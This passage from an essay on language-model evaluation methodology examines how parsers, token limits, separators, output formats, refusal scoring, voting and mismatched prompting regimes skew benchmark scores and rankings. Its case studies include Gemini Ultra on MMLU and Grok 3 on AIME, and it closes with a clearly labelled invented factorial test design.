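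Raising the temperature moves the model's answers closer to an even split, so a close match with the annotators may hold at only one setting. A tester who picks the setting that fits best needs to confirm the match on new items. For some datasets, the division among human readers is also the wrong target. In iSarcasmEval, people labelled their own tweets, so a tweet that divides readers still has a correct label, and the readers may lack the context to find it.

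## Wording, answer format and answer extraction as confounds

Two prompting regimes differ in more than the feature the tester wants to study. Demonstrations also make the prompt longer, add separators between examples and give the model a layout to copy. A chain of thought lengthens the reply from a few tokens to several hundred, so it may hit a length limit, and the parser has more text from which to extract the wrong answer. Any of these side effects can raise or lower a score, whereas repeated runs of one prompt differ only through sampling and small numerical effects.

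Splitting accuracy into two factors shows how large the effects can be. If the tester counts unparseable replies as wrong,

accuracy = share of replies that parse × accuracy on those replies

Suppose a model is right in 80% of the replies that parse. If demonstrations raise the share that parse from 60% to 95%, measured accuracy rises 28 points, from 48% to 76%, although the model has become no better at the task.

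A majority vote can produce the same kind of gain. Suppose a fifth of all runs fail to parse, at random, and the runs that do parse are always right on 80% of items and always wrong on the rest. A single run per item then scores 64%. With five runs per item, at least one almost always parses, so a vote that ignores the failures scores nearly 80%, even though it corrects no wrong labels.

A parser can also return a wrong label, which is harder to notice than a failure because it doesn't raise the parser's failure rate. A simple parser may check each allowed label in turn and return the first one that occurs anywhere in the reply. If it checks "sarcastic" before "not sarcastic", it will read "Answer: not sarcastic" as "sarcastic", because the second label contains the first.

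### Zero to eight demonstrations on AG News

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 AG News articles into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The prompt asked for the category name only and included zero to eight demonstrations. The table gives the macro-F1 scores they published for Llama 3.3 70B using two different parsers.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
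|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, first parser | 0.796 | 0.542 | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.256 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, second parser | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

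One demonstration raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 34 points. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the model could already classify the articles and only needed to see the answer format. This is plausible, but they don't report how many of its replies failed to parse. If the model judged the articles equally well under both prompts, a failure rate of about 56% without demonstrations would account for the whole gain. The fall back to 0.553 with eight demonstrations also looks more like a format problem than a loss of ability, but confirming this would require the failure rate too.

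For Llama 3.3 70B, the first parser failed on 19.5% of replies with no demonstrations and 76% with five. The second failed on none with no demonstrations and 2% with five. Going from zero to five demonstrations therefore lowered the model's score by 54 points under the first parser and 12 under the second. With no demonstrations, the model ranked fourth of five under the first parser and first under the second.

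Dwivedi and Soni attribute the failures to wordy replies in which the first parser could not find the label. Their example is a long sentence ending "I would classify this as: World", with the label in bold. But the first parser, as printed in the paper, searches the whole reply for each label and ignores case, so it would have found "World". The example also has 19 words and three punctuation marks before the label. Because the researchers capped replies at 20 tokens, this one would have been cut off before the label, and neither parser could have recovered it.

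The printed parsers can't have produced the published scores either. Whenever the second parser finds "World", "Sports" or "Business", the first also finds a label, so the second can recover only replies with variant spellings of the fourth label, such as "Science & Technology". With five demonstrations, it recovered at least 148 of the 200 replies. If all 148 were labelled Science/Technology, at most 51 could be right, because the sample contains only 51 such articles, and macro-F1 could not exceed about 0.50, but the reported figure is 0.785. Dwivedi and Soni probably ran a stricter first parser than the one they printed, perhaps one that accepted only a bare label.

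They also take the second parser's low failure rate as proof that the remaining losses are real misclassifications, which doesn't follow because this parser returns the first label word it finds. For example, it would label the reply "This World Cup report belongs in Sports" as World. If demonstrations in the prompt lead to longer replies, such errors would increase.

The demonstrations are another possible cause. Dwivedi and Soni ordered them by class, which can introduce the label-frequency and recency biases described earlier, and a prompt with fewer than four demonstrations has no example of at least one class. They used one fixed selection procedure and acknowledge that other demonstrations might give different curves. The study is good evidence that a parser can change a model's score by 50 points, but much weaker evidence about how demonstrations affect Llama 3.3 70B.

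### Answer-only chains of thought and token limits

On multiple-choice questions, the prompts that *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* labels "chain-of-thought" told the models to give only an answer. The researchers later reran four of the models on 500 ARC-Challenge questions, allowing up to four short reasoning steps and requiring the answer on a separate last line. They also applied a second parser to the same replies. The table shows percentages averaged over the four models.

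| Prompt | Accuracy, main parser | Accuracy, second parser | Replies with no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, answer only | 57.9 | 72.9 | 3.3 |
| Chain of thought, short reasoning allowed | 89.3 | 92.0 | 7.4 |
| Few-shot chain of thought, answer only | 63.8 | 69.6 | 0.6 |
| Few-shot chain of thought, short reasoning allowed | 82.3 | 85.8 | 9.9 |

Without demonstrations, allowing reasoning raised accuracy by 31 points with the main parser and 19 with the second. About 12 points of the apparent gain therefore depended on which parser extracted the answers. The other 19 may not all come from reasoning, since the new prompt also asked for a clearer answer line. The published averages don't show whether the ranking of the four models changed.

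A token limit can affect one prompting regime but not another, because twenty tokens are enough for a label but far too few for a chain of thought. In the same study, Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model trained to reason at length, scored 4.2% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K with a zero-shot prompt. The parser found no answer in 95.8% of its replies. Replies were limited to 512 tokens, and their average length was between 1,936 and 2,002 characters under the three prompting strategies. At about four characters per token, that is close to 500 tokens, so most replies were probably cut off mid-reasoning.

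The researchers describe this as a failure to produce answers in the required form, which is accurate for their set-up. But the score is a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability. Its accuracy was 45.4% under a more lenient parser, which searched the whole reply for a likely answer. This figure is uncertain too, because such a parser can pick up a number that isn't the model's final answer.

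The study also includes a near-perfect score that was probably a parsing error. In its first version of TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the correct answer was option A on all 500 questions, and Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 99.6% and 100%. After the researchers shuffled the options and revised the prompt and the parser, the model's score fell to between 0.6% and 10%. A model that always chose A would have scored 23.8% on the shuffled questions. Most likely, the original parser had extracted an "A" from replies that contained no answer. The researchers replaced these results in their main rankings.

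### Placeholders, wrappers and separators

A model can also follow the format instruction too literally. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, re-examined a method that skips or repeats some of a network's layers for each question. The method's original prompt asked for the answer to a mathematics problem "formatted strictly as `\boxed{ANSWER}`". Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder word ANSWER in 43.8% of its replies.

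Westerhoff and colleagues added one solved example, "What is 1+1?", with the answer 2 in a box. Copying almost disappeared, and accuracy on 10,000 problems rose from 22.1% to 33.7%. An example this trivial can't have taught the model any competition mathematics, but a reader comparing the zero-shot and one-shot scores would attribute the gain of nearly 12 points to adaptation.

Two other models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-32B, gave no boxed answer in more than 98% of replies to the original prompt. They tended to start explaining and hit the 50-token limit. Both scored below 1%, and adding the example raised their scores to 22.6% and 34.8%. Qwen3-32B also rose from fifth of six models with the original prompt to second with the added example. It came first, with 51.4%, when the researchers used a different wording of the request and example in the model's own chat layout.

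The prompt also explains a published result. With the original prompt, the layer-skipping method improved accuracy only on models whose answer format the prompt had broken, and using one fixed choice of layers for all questions worked better than choosing layers for each question. Neither approach improved accuracy once the example was added, because the earlier gains had come from repairing the answer format.

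Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how much such failures contribute to differences between prompts. Four models answered questions from seven benchmarks inside five "wrappers", instructions that specify the form of the reply, such as a bare answer, a JSON object (a data format that programs can read) or reasoning followed by an answer. The study produced 140,000 replies. The index is the range of accuracy across wrappers:

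FSI = highest accuracy under any wrapper − lowest accuracy under any wrapper

A second index does the same for the share of replies that can be parsed. The table gives the averages over the seven benchmarks in percentage points.

| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of parseable share |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

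When asked for JSON without markup, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a code fence. Only 2.8% of its replies parsed, and its accuracy was 0.7%. Six of the seven benchmarks offer between two and five options, so guessing would have scored far higher. A score below guessing is a warning that the parser needs checking. Phi-4 broke an explicit instruction, which matters to a developer whose program has to read the output, but its score doesn't show whether it knew the answers.

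Mehta found that, with model, benchmark and wrapper held constant, a 10-point rise in the parseable share was associated with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. The two-factor formula predicts this if about 80% of the additional parseable replies are right. One wrapper was tested unfairly because it asked for reasoning before the answer but had the same 24-token limit as the others. Mehta reports ranges of scores but not whether the ranking of the models changed.

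Few-shot prompts, unlike zero-shot prompts, need something to separate the examples. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign, and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the accuracy of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters varied by 18 to 29 points, and that of Llama-3.1-70B by 16. GPT-4o ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an "@", but its average was 69.3%, so the question mark was an outlier. On ARC-Challenge, the open models varied by only 2 to 10 points. Su and colleagues could put any of the compared models first on MMLU by changing the separator.

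Su and colleagues also found that the separator between examples had a large effect in classification. They used Banking77, in which models sort bank customers' questions by purpose, and replaced the label names with codes such as "class_01", so that a model could learn their meaning only from the demonstrations. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B ranged from about 20% with a space between examples to 80% with a line break. A poor separator could therefore hide a model's ability to learn a new mapping.

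Su and colleagues suggest telling the model which separator the prompt uses. This raised the average score across all separators by 1.5 to 27.9 points in the three models they tested it on. They describe this as greater robustness, but the average can rise without the gap between the best and worst separators narrowing.

### Twelve models under 26 configurations

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on rankings. A harness is the program that builds the prompts, runs the model and scores the answers. Parupudi gave 12 open models the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 configurations, which varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the method of reading the answer. Gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89%, depending on the configuration.

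Four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration. Llama3.3-70b and Mixtral-8x7b each won only once, by one and three questions respectively, so those two results mean little. The other two winners usually had solid leads, with Gemma4-31b winning 16 configurations by a median of 181.5 questions and Qwen3-14b winning eight by a median of 98.5. Changing the option labels from letters to digits was enough to put Qwen3-14b ahead of Gemma4-31b in all six option orders.

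Parupudi also argues that leaderboards "manufacture" the order of neighbouring models. When two neighbours were each consistently right or consistently wrong on a question under all 26 configurations, they almost always had the same result. The gaps between them came from questions on which at least one model's result varied. But the same pattern would appear even if one model knew much more than the other. A model that doesn't know an answer and guesses afresh each time will be wrong all 26 times on fewer than one question in a thousand, so nearly all the questions it doesn't know would count as inconsistent. The changes of winner are better evidence that the harness matters.

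### Matching text, comparing probabilities and forcing a label

Parupudi varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the method of reading the answer. The last had the largest effect. The models averaged 75% accuracy under the reference configuration, but only 60% of answers stayed right in every option order, 40% in every prompt format, and 31% both when Parupudi parsed a reply and when Parupudi compared the likelihood of the options. Gemma4-31b fell from first place to ninth or tenth under the likelihood method. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from unparseable ones, so the losses may include both.

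Neither searching a model's reply for a label nor comparing the labels' probabilities as the next token is always better for classification. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Next Token*, tested Llama 2 models on seven datasets with more than 30 prompts for each. On AG News, the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6% with the text search and 48.2% with the probability comparison. On the other six datasets, comparing probabilities scored higher, by up to 14 points. The text search scored below 50% on three sentiment datasets with two labels, which suggests that many replies contained no label.

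Reading label probabilities avoids parse failures, but the probabilities depend on the last few words of the prompt. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a prompt ending "It is a" favours "tree", while "It is an" favours "insect", whatever the text is about. The model may also be about to write "so" or "very" before the label. Qian and colleagues therefore added meaningless placeholder tokens to the end of the prompt and read the label probabilities at several later positions. With Llama 2, accuracy on AG News rose to 80.1%, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 15 points to 3. These figures may not hold for current models.

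Forced structured output is a third method. At each step, the program blocks every token that can't lead to an allowed reply and rescales the remaining probabilities:

new probability of an allowed token = its old probability / total probability of all allowed tokens

Restricting a model's output to the allowed labels ensures that every complete reply parses, but the recorded label may depend on a small share of the model's probability. Suppose that, after the train sentence, a model would begin its reply with "The" 90% of the time, "not" 6% and "sarcastic" 4%. If only the two labels are allowed, it answers "not sarcastic" 60% of the time, even though it might nearly always have written "The text is sarcastic" without the restriction.

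Forcing the model to give a label also removes the chain of thought unless the required format leaves room for reasoning before the label. Mehta recommends forced output for systems that need a strict format but did not test it.

The three methods therefore measure somewhat different things. Text matching tests whether the model can choose a label and write it in the requested format. Label probabilities show which label the model rates most likely at one point in the text, and forced output shows which label it produces when it can write only a label. Comparing a zero-shot score from label probabilities with a chain-of-thought score from parsed text changes both what is measured and how the model is prompted.

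### Refusals and replies without a label

Some replies contain no usable label because the model refuses to answer, gives two labels or reaches the token limit. The tester can count them as wrong, leave them out, replace them with a default label or ask again. Each choice can favour a different prompting regime.

Suppose a tester compares direct answering with a chain of thought on 100 tweets, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. The model gets 57 of the easy tweets and 20 of the hard ones right when it answers directly. It would give the same answers with a chain of thought, but on 30 of the hard tweets its reasoning reaches the token limit before it gives a label. It gets five of the other ten hard tweets right.

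| Scoring rule | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out failures | 77 of 100 (77.0%) | 62 of 70 (88.6%) |
| Count failures as wrong | 77 of 100 (77.0%) | 62 of 100 (62.0%) |
| Use only the 70 tweets with a label from both | 62 of 70 (88.6%) | 62 of 70 (88.6%) |

Leaving out the failures makes chain of thought look almost 12 points better, because it removes the hard tweets from only the chain-of-thought test. Counting the failures as wrong makes chain of thought look 15 points worse. The third row shows that the model judged the shared tweets equally well under both regimes, but those tweets are mostly easy, so 88.6% is too high an estimate for the full set.

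When the rate of failures is substantial, a range is more honest than a single figure:

correct / all items ≤ accuracy if every reply had parsed ≤ (correct + failures) / all items

The range for chain of thought is 62% to 92%, too wide to show whether it is better or worse than direct answering. Running the 30 tweets again with a higher token limit would settle the question.

Counting replies that fail to parse as wrong is the right rule for someone who will use the same model, prompt and parser in practice and has no other way to label those items. Mehta used this rule, as did Dwivedi and Soni in their main results. Dwivedi and Soni also define a score based only on replies that parse, but warn that failures may not be spread evenly over the classes.

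Refusals are especially likely to be uneven. In a test of hate speech detection, a model may refuse mainly when the text is hateful, so leaving out refusals would remove many of the items that the test is about. A default label can hide refusals altogether. If 90% of the texts are harmless and the program records every refusal as "not hateful", a model that refuses everything scores 90%. A tester should record refusals separately from other failures, because a better parser can recover a badly formatted label but not one the model never gave. Service settings can also affect whether a model answers, and Dwivedi and Soni switched off Gemini's content filters to keep them from blocking ordinary news articles.

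### Sensitivity that comes from rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that models may be less sensitive to wording than these studies suggest, if so many of the differences come from misreading the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared the usual scoring rules with a second language model acting as judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.

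On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points under the usual scoring to 0.5 with the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the templates rank the models in the same order. Replacing the judge, a Gemini model, with GPT-4o-mini made little difference.

But on the multiple-choice benchmarks, the "usual scoring" compared label likelihoods, while the judge read a written reply. Hua and colleagues therefore changed both how the model answered and how strictly they scored it. The written answers varied less than the label likelihoods, but this result can't show how much of the earlier variation came from rigid text matching.

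Their results on MATH, a set of competition problems, are a cleaner test, because both methods scored written replies. The rule-based parser could recognise equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. A carefully written parser can therefore be as stable as a judge. Such a parser should be easier to write for classification than for mathematics, because the allowed labels are few and known in advance.

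Hua and colleagues also had people check the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 73% of the questions overall, 86% on ARC-Challenge and only 52% on GPQA Diamond. These judgements don't depend on a rigid parser, so the wording changed whether the model was right on roughly a quarter of the questions. A stable average score can hide such changes, as it can between repeated runs.

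## Comparing models tested under different regimes

A new parser or separator can reorder models even when all of them get the same treatment. Rankings become harder still to interpret when each model's score comes from a different prompting regime. If model A's score comes from regime 1 and model B's from regime 2, the gap between them has two parts:

A₁ − B₂ = (A₁ − B₁) + (B₁ − B₂)

The first bracket compares the models under the same regime. The second measures the effect of the regime on model B alone. Someone who sees only A₁ and B₂ can't separate the two. Comparisons of this kind led to public disputes over Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Both models are long out of date, but the companies published enough other scores to show what was wrong with the comparisons.

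### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

Google's *Gemini* report gives Gemini Ultra's accuracy on MMLU as 90.04% and compares it with the previous best, GPT-4's 86.4%. It also calls Gemini Ultra the first model to beat human experts, whose accuracy MMLU's creators put at 89.8%. But OpenAI tested GPT-4 with five demonstrations, while Google had Gemini Ultra write 32 chains of thought for each question and combined them using its own rule. The report also gives Gemini Ultra's score with five demonstrations and GPT-4's score with Google's method.

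| Regime | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five demonstrations | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 32 chains of thought with Google's rule | 90.0 | 87.3 |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the first row, and Gemini Ultra leads by 2.7 points in the second. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

The headline comparison set Gemini's score in the second row against GPT-4's in the first, a gap of 3.6 points. That gap equals Gemini's 2.7-point lead under Google's rule plus the 0.9 points that GPT-4 gains from the rule, which makes the headline look only slightly unfair. But it also equals the 6.3 points that Gemini gains from the rule minus Gemini's 2.7-point deficit with five demonstrations. Both calculations are correct. The difference between the models depends on the regime, so subtracting the regime's effect doesn't leave a single "true" gap.

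### How the routing rule works

Google calls its rule uncertainty-routed chain of thought. It has three steps for each question:

1. The model writes 32 chains of thought, and a program counts the final answers.
2. If the most common answer's share passes a threshold, the program records that answer.
3. Otherwise, the program ignores the chains and records the model's greedy answer, given without any reasoning.

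Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 chains answer B, the program records B. If the most common answer is C, with only 14 chains, the program records the greedy answer instead, even if none of the chains reached it.

Google chose the threshold separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions, which are not part of the test. A threshold of zero turns the rule into a plain majority vote, and one above 100% turns it into greedy answering. With a well-chosen threshold, the rule should therefore do about as well as the better of the two, and may do better than both.

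| Regime in Google's tests | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer only | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| Vote over 32 chains only | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Routing rule | 90.0 | 87.3 |

Gemini Ultra leads only under the routing rule. GPT-4 gained nothing from routing beyond what it had already gained from the vote. For Gemini, the rule beat the plain vote by 5 points, and all of that gain must come from questions that fell below the threshold. If f is their share of the test,

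routed score − voted score = f × (greedy accuracy − voted accuracy, both on those questions)

Google doesn't report f. If f was a fifth, Gemini's direct answers to those questions were 25 percentage points more accurate than its majority votes. This fits Google's explanation that chains of thought can lower accuracy when the model is inconsistent. The record score therefore came partly from using direct answers instead of chain-of-thought votes on those questions.

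In Google's tests, GPT-4 scored 84.2% with greedy decoding, about 2 points below the score OpenAI had reported and almost level with Gemini. Google doesn't describe the prompts it used for the greedy runs, so they may have differed from OpenAI's. Still, part of GPT-4's lead with five demonstrations may depend on who ran the test.

Google disclosed all of these figures. Its main results table lists the regime beside each MMLU score, including the score Google got by running GPT-4 under Google's own rule. The headline is also defensible as a claim about a record, which is the best result anyone has achieved by any method, but by that standard the score to beat was the 87.3% in Google's own table.

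Within days, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, responded with *Steering at the Frontier*. Microsoft had run GPT-4 with a version of Medprompt, a method that combines demonstrations, chains of thought and voting. According to McKay, in *Microsoft Shares New Prompting Techniques*, GPT-4 now scored 90.10%, which was 0.06 points, or about eight questions, ahead of Gemini Ultra.

### Grok 3 and o3-mini on a 30-question test

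xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the company's reasoning model, Grok 3 (Think), scored 93.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. xAI labelled the score cons@64, which is the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 runs. The chart also included o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort, but showed only its pass@1, the accuracy of a single run.

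Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures below. The score for o3-mini-high came from the independent leaderboard *MathArena* (2025), which gives each model four attempts at every problem.

| Model | One run | Vote over 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82.0 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | not shown |

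On single runs, o3-mini-high scored higher than both Grok models. The mini version of Grok scored higher than the other Grok model on single runs but lower after majority voting.

LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reports that Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of cheating and wrote that "o3-mini is better in every eval compared to grok 3". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used".

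Babuschkin had a point about how the companies draw their charts. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), solid bars show single-run scores and shaded extensions show majority-vote scores over 64 runs. But OpenAI published both scores for both models it compared. On AIME 2024, its reasoning model o1 scored 74.4% with one run and 83.3% with the vote, while GPT-4o scored 9.3% and 13.4%.

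Data Phoenix also describes a later OpenAI chart that did compare a single run with a vote, in which o3-mini-high with one run beat o1 with a majority vote over 64 runs. Only o1 had extra runs, so they can't explain o3-mini-high's win, but they may explain all of the win in xAI's chart, where the winning model had them.

Power's claim was also too broad if it covered the whole Grok 3 family. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini (Think) in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

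Each question on a 30-question test is worth 3.3 points, so Grok 3's lead in xAI's chart was two questions, and o3-mini-high's lead over Grok 3 on single runs was fewer than three. If every question were equally hard, a model that solves 26 out of 30 on average would score between 23 and 29 on about 95% of such tests. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that range suggests because the models answered the same questions, but a gap of two or three questions is still weak evidence that one model is better at mathematics. Vals AI, a company that tests models, runs each model eight times on the AIME and averages the scores. This reduces the variation between runs, but the AIME still has only 30 questions each year.

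xAI could have filled the gap in its chart cheaply. At the price of $4.40 per million output tokens that Vals AI lists for o3-mini, 64 runs on all 30 questions would have cost about $170, assuming 20,000 tokens per reply.

### Matching runs, tokens or money

A vote over 64 runs costs about 64 times as much as a single run. OpenAI raised o1's score on AIME 2024 further, to 93%, by having a trained scoring model choose among 1,000 answers. The single run, the vote and this method all used the same weights, so "o1's AIME score" is hard to interpret without knowing the budget. Even single runs can differ greatly in cost, because one reasoning model may write far more than another. In Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, Nathan Lambert wrote of the Grok 3 charts that, without exact details, nobody could tell what each model had cost to run.

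A fair comparison might give both models the same number of runs, tokens or dollars, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose Grok 4 writes 10,000 tokens per question and Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model from the same company, writes 6,000. In 2025, the software developer Willison recorded prices of $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4 and $0.50 for Grok 4 Fast. Ignoring the cost of reading the prompt, Grok 4 Fast would get one run for each run of Grok 4 if both had equal runs, about 1.7 if they had equal tokens, and 50 if they had equal dollars.

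| What the tester matches | Runs of Grok 4 Fast per run of Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| Runs | 1 |
| Tokens | 1.7 |
| Money | 50 |

Giving each model the same number of runs favours models that reason at length, since a run can contain any amount of reasoning. Giving each the same number of tokens favours concise models, and also large ones, because each token from a large model takes more computation. Token counts also aren't directly comparable, since models from different developers may split the same text differently. Spending the same amount of money on each model favours small models and companies that charge low prices, and a price cut can change the ranking without any change to the models.

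Comparing models at equal monetary cost is usually right for someone with 50,000 tweets to label, but a researcher studying how efficiently models reason would do better to compare them at equal token counts. In either case, testers shouldn't make every model use its budget on majority voting, because voting lowers some models' accuracy.

Models with similar scores can have used very different amounts of compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses experiments that sampled many answers to each problem. Between scores of about 20% and 80%, the compute required grew roughly exponentially with the score. Those results apply to sampling when answers are easy to check, so they don't carry over directly to majority voting, which can stop improving much sooner.

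Plotting accuracy against cost lets evaluators compare models without choosing a single budget. *From Medprompt to o1*, a Microsoft study of medical questions, did this in 2024 and found that o1-preview was the most accurate option, while GPT-4o was cheaper. The choice between them therefore depended on how much accuracy was worth to the user.

### The same prompt for all or the best prompt for each

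Even when models have equal budgets, evaluators must still decide what to put in the prompt. Using the same prompt for every model prevents anyone from favouring a model by working harder on its prompt. It is also the right test for a company that wants to replace the model in an existing system without rewriting the prompts.

Giving every model the same prompt may not make a comparison fair, since a separator or format instruction that suits one model can lower another's score. Demonstrations are a particular problem when a test includes reasoning models. *From Medprompt to o1* found that few-shot prompting made o1 less accurate, so a test that gave every model five demonstrations would have understated what o1 could do.

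Using the best prompt for each model avoids this penalty and is closer to what a team does when it builds a new system around a chosen model. It also gives a better estimate of the most a model can do. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU with five demonstrations but 90.10% with Medprompt, so the lower score was a poor measure of its limits.

The weakness of this approach is that "best" means the best prompt anyone has found so far. Developers know their own models well and have little reason to work as hard on a rival's. Google's result shows this problem even though Google applied the same routing rule to both models and tuned the threshold for each. Gemini gained 6 points over its greedy score, while GPT-4 gained 3. Google had devised the rule and reported that Gemini scored highest with it. Six days later, Microsoft published a different rule that suited GPT-4 better.

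A score obtained with a tuned prompt measures both the model and the work that went into the prompt. To compare models, the tester has to put the same work into each model's prompt, for instance by trying the same number of candidate prompts on the same validation questions. Scores from a prompt shared by all the models are also worth publishing, because the difference between a model's two scores shows how much it depends on tuning.

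### How developers state the regime

Some developers now report more about their test conditions. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that o4-mini, when able to run Python code, scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 with a single run and 100% with a majority vote over eight runs. OpenAI warned readers not to compare these results with those of models without tool access. A model that can run code can have a program do the calculations or check every case, so the test demands different skills.

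xAI launched Grok 4 three months later. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives separate results for the model alone, with tools, and with several agents working in parallel, beside rivals' scores with tools. The result for parallel agents has the same problem as the Grok 3 chart if readers compare it with a rival's single run, because several agents working on a question also use more computation than one.

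In August 2026, xAI's launch page for Grok 4.6 included a table comparing four models on ten benchmarks. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), a blog post about the launch, notes that rivals had the top score on seven of the ten. The column headings include Grok's reasoning effort, as in "Grok 4.6 High". According to a footnote, rivals' scores are "the best of self-reported or publicly available results".

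A table that uses the best available score for each rival still mixes regimes, since one score may come from a single run and another from a majority vote or a test with different tools. But this selection favours the rivals, whereas xAI's comparison for Grok 3 favoured its own model. A win for Grok 4.6 in such a table is therefore fairly convincing, while a loss may be due to the rival having a better prompt or more compute.

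## Designing and testing a comparison between regimes

A comparison between models is unreliable when the regimes differ, as is a comparison between regimes when the prompts differ in several ways at once. To measure what demonstrations and reasoning each contribute to sarcasm detection, a tester can vary them separately while keeping the model and the set of tweets the same.

### Six cells, five runs each

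The design crosses three kinds of demonstrations (none, four with correct labels, and the same four with random labels) with reasoning off or on. Running each of the six combinations five times on 200 tweets produces 6,000 replies. For each combination, the five runs give the average accuracy of a single run, the accuracy of a majority vote, and how often two runs give a tweet the same label. The results below are invented.

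| Demonstrations | Reasoning | Single run | Vote over five | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | off | 68 | 69.5 | 90 |
| Random labels | off | 74 | 75.5 | 90 |
| Correct labels | off | 76 | 77.0 | 95 |
| None | on | 76 | 81.5 | 83 |
| Random labels | on | 73 | 78.5 | 83 |
| Correct labels | on | 77 | 81.0 | 87 |

Correct demonstrations alone and reasoning alone both score 76% on single runs. When both use majority voting, reasoning scores 4.5 points higher because more of its errors change from run to run. A tester who used voting only in the reasoning conditions would wrongly credit the whole gain to reasoning.

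The demonstrations in every cell should show only a text and its label, because worked reasoning would have to argue for the random labels too. The model may copy these short answers and skip its own reasoning, so the tester should check the length of the replies. If four labels are picked at random from two options, all four will be correct in one draw out of 16 on average, so a single draw is not enough. The tester can draw new demonstrations for each tweet from a separate pool and keep the same ones for all five runs on that tweet, so that agreement between runs still measures repeatability. Every cell needs the same answer line, a high enough token limit and a check for parse failures.

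Each contrast between cells still leaves something uncontrolled.

| Contrast | What it isolates | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels minus no demonstrations | The label set, layout, kind of text and extra length together | A prompt of equal length, with unrelated, unlabelled text in place of the demonstrations |
| Correct minus random labels | Which label goes with which text | A test with swapped or symbolic labels, since a model may ignore random ones |
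| Reasoning on minus off | The content of the reasoning, the extra tokens and any shift in threshold together | A reply of equal length without useful content, such as a copied passage, and separate counts of misses and false alarms |
| Vote minus single run | The effect of combining runs | The same number of votes in every cell |

The length-matched controls are imperfect because irrelevant text can distract a model as well as lengthen its prompt. Testing two kinds of filler would show whether the choice of filler affects the results.

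### Why the effects don't add up

Many papers compare zero-shot direct answering with few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. In the invented results, that comparison gives a gain of 9 points, from 68% to 77%. Adding either demonstrations or reasoning alone gives 8 points, and then adding the other gives 1 more. The share of the gain credited to each therefore depends on which is added first.

Varying each factor alone doesn't solve the problem. Each adds 8 points to the baseline, which suggests a score of 84% with both, 7 points more than the actual result. This discrepancy is the interaction:

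interaction = (77 − 76) − (76 − 68) = −7

The average effect of each factor is 4.5 points, which matches neither the 8-point gain nor the 1-point gain. A tester should therefore report every cell, not just the averages. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this kind of fully crossed design, testing 27 combinations of three types of prompt constraint on the same 164 programming problems.

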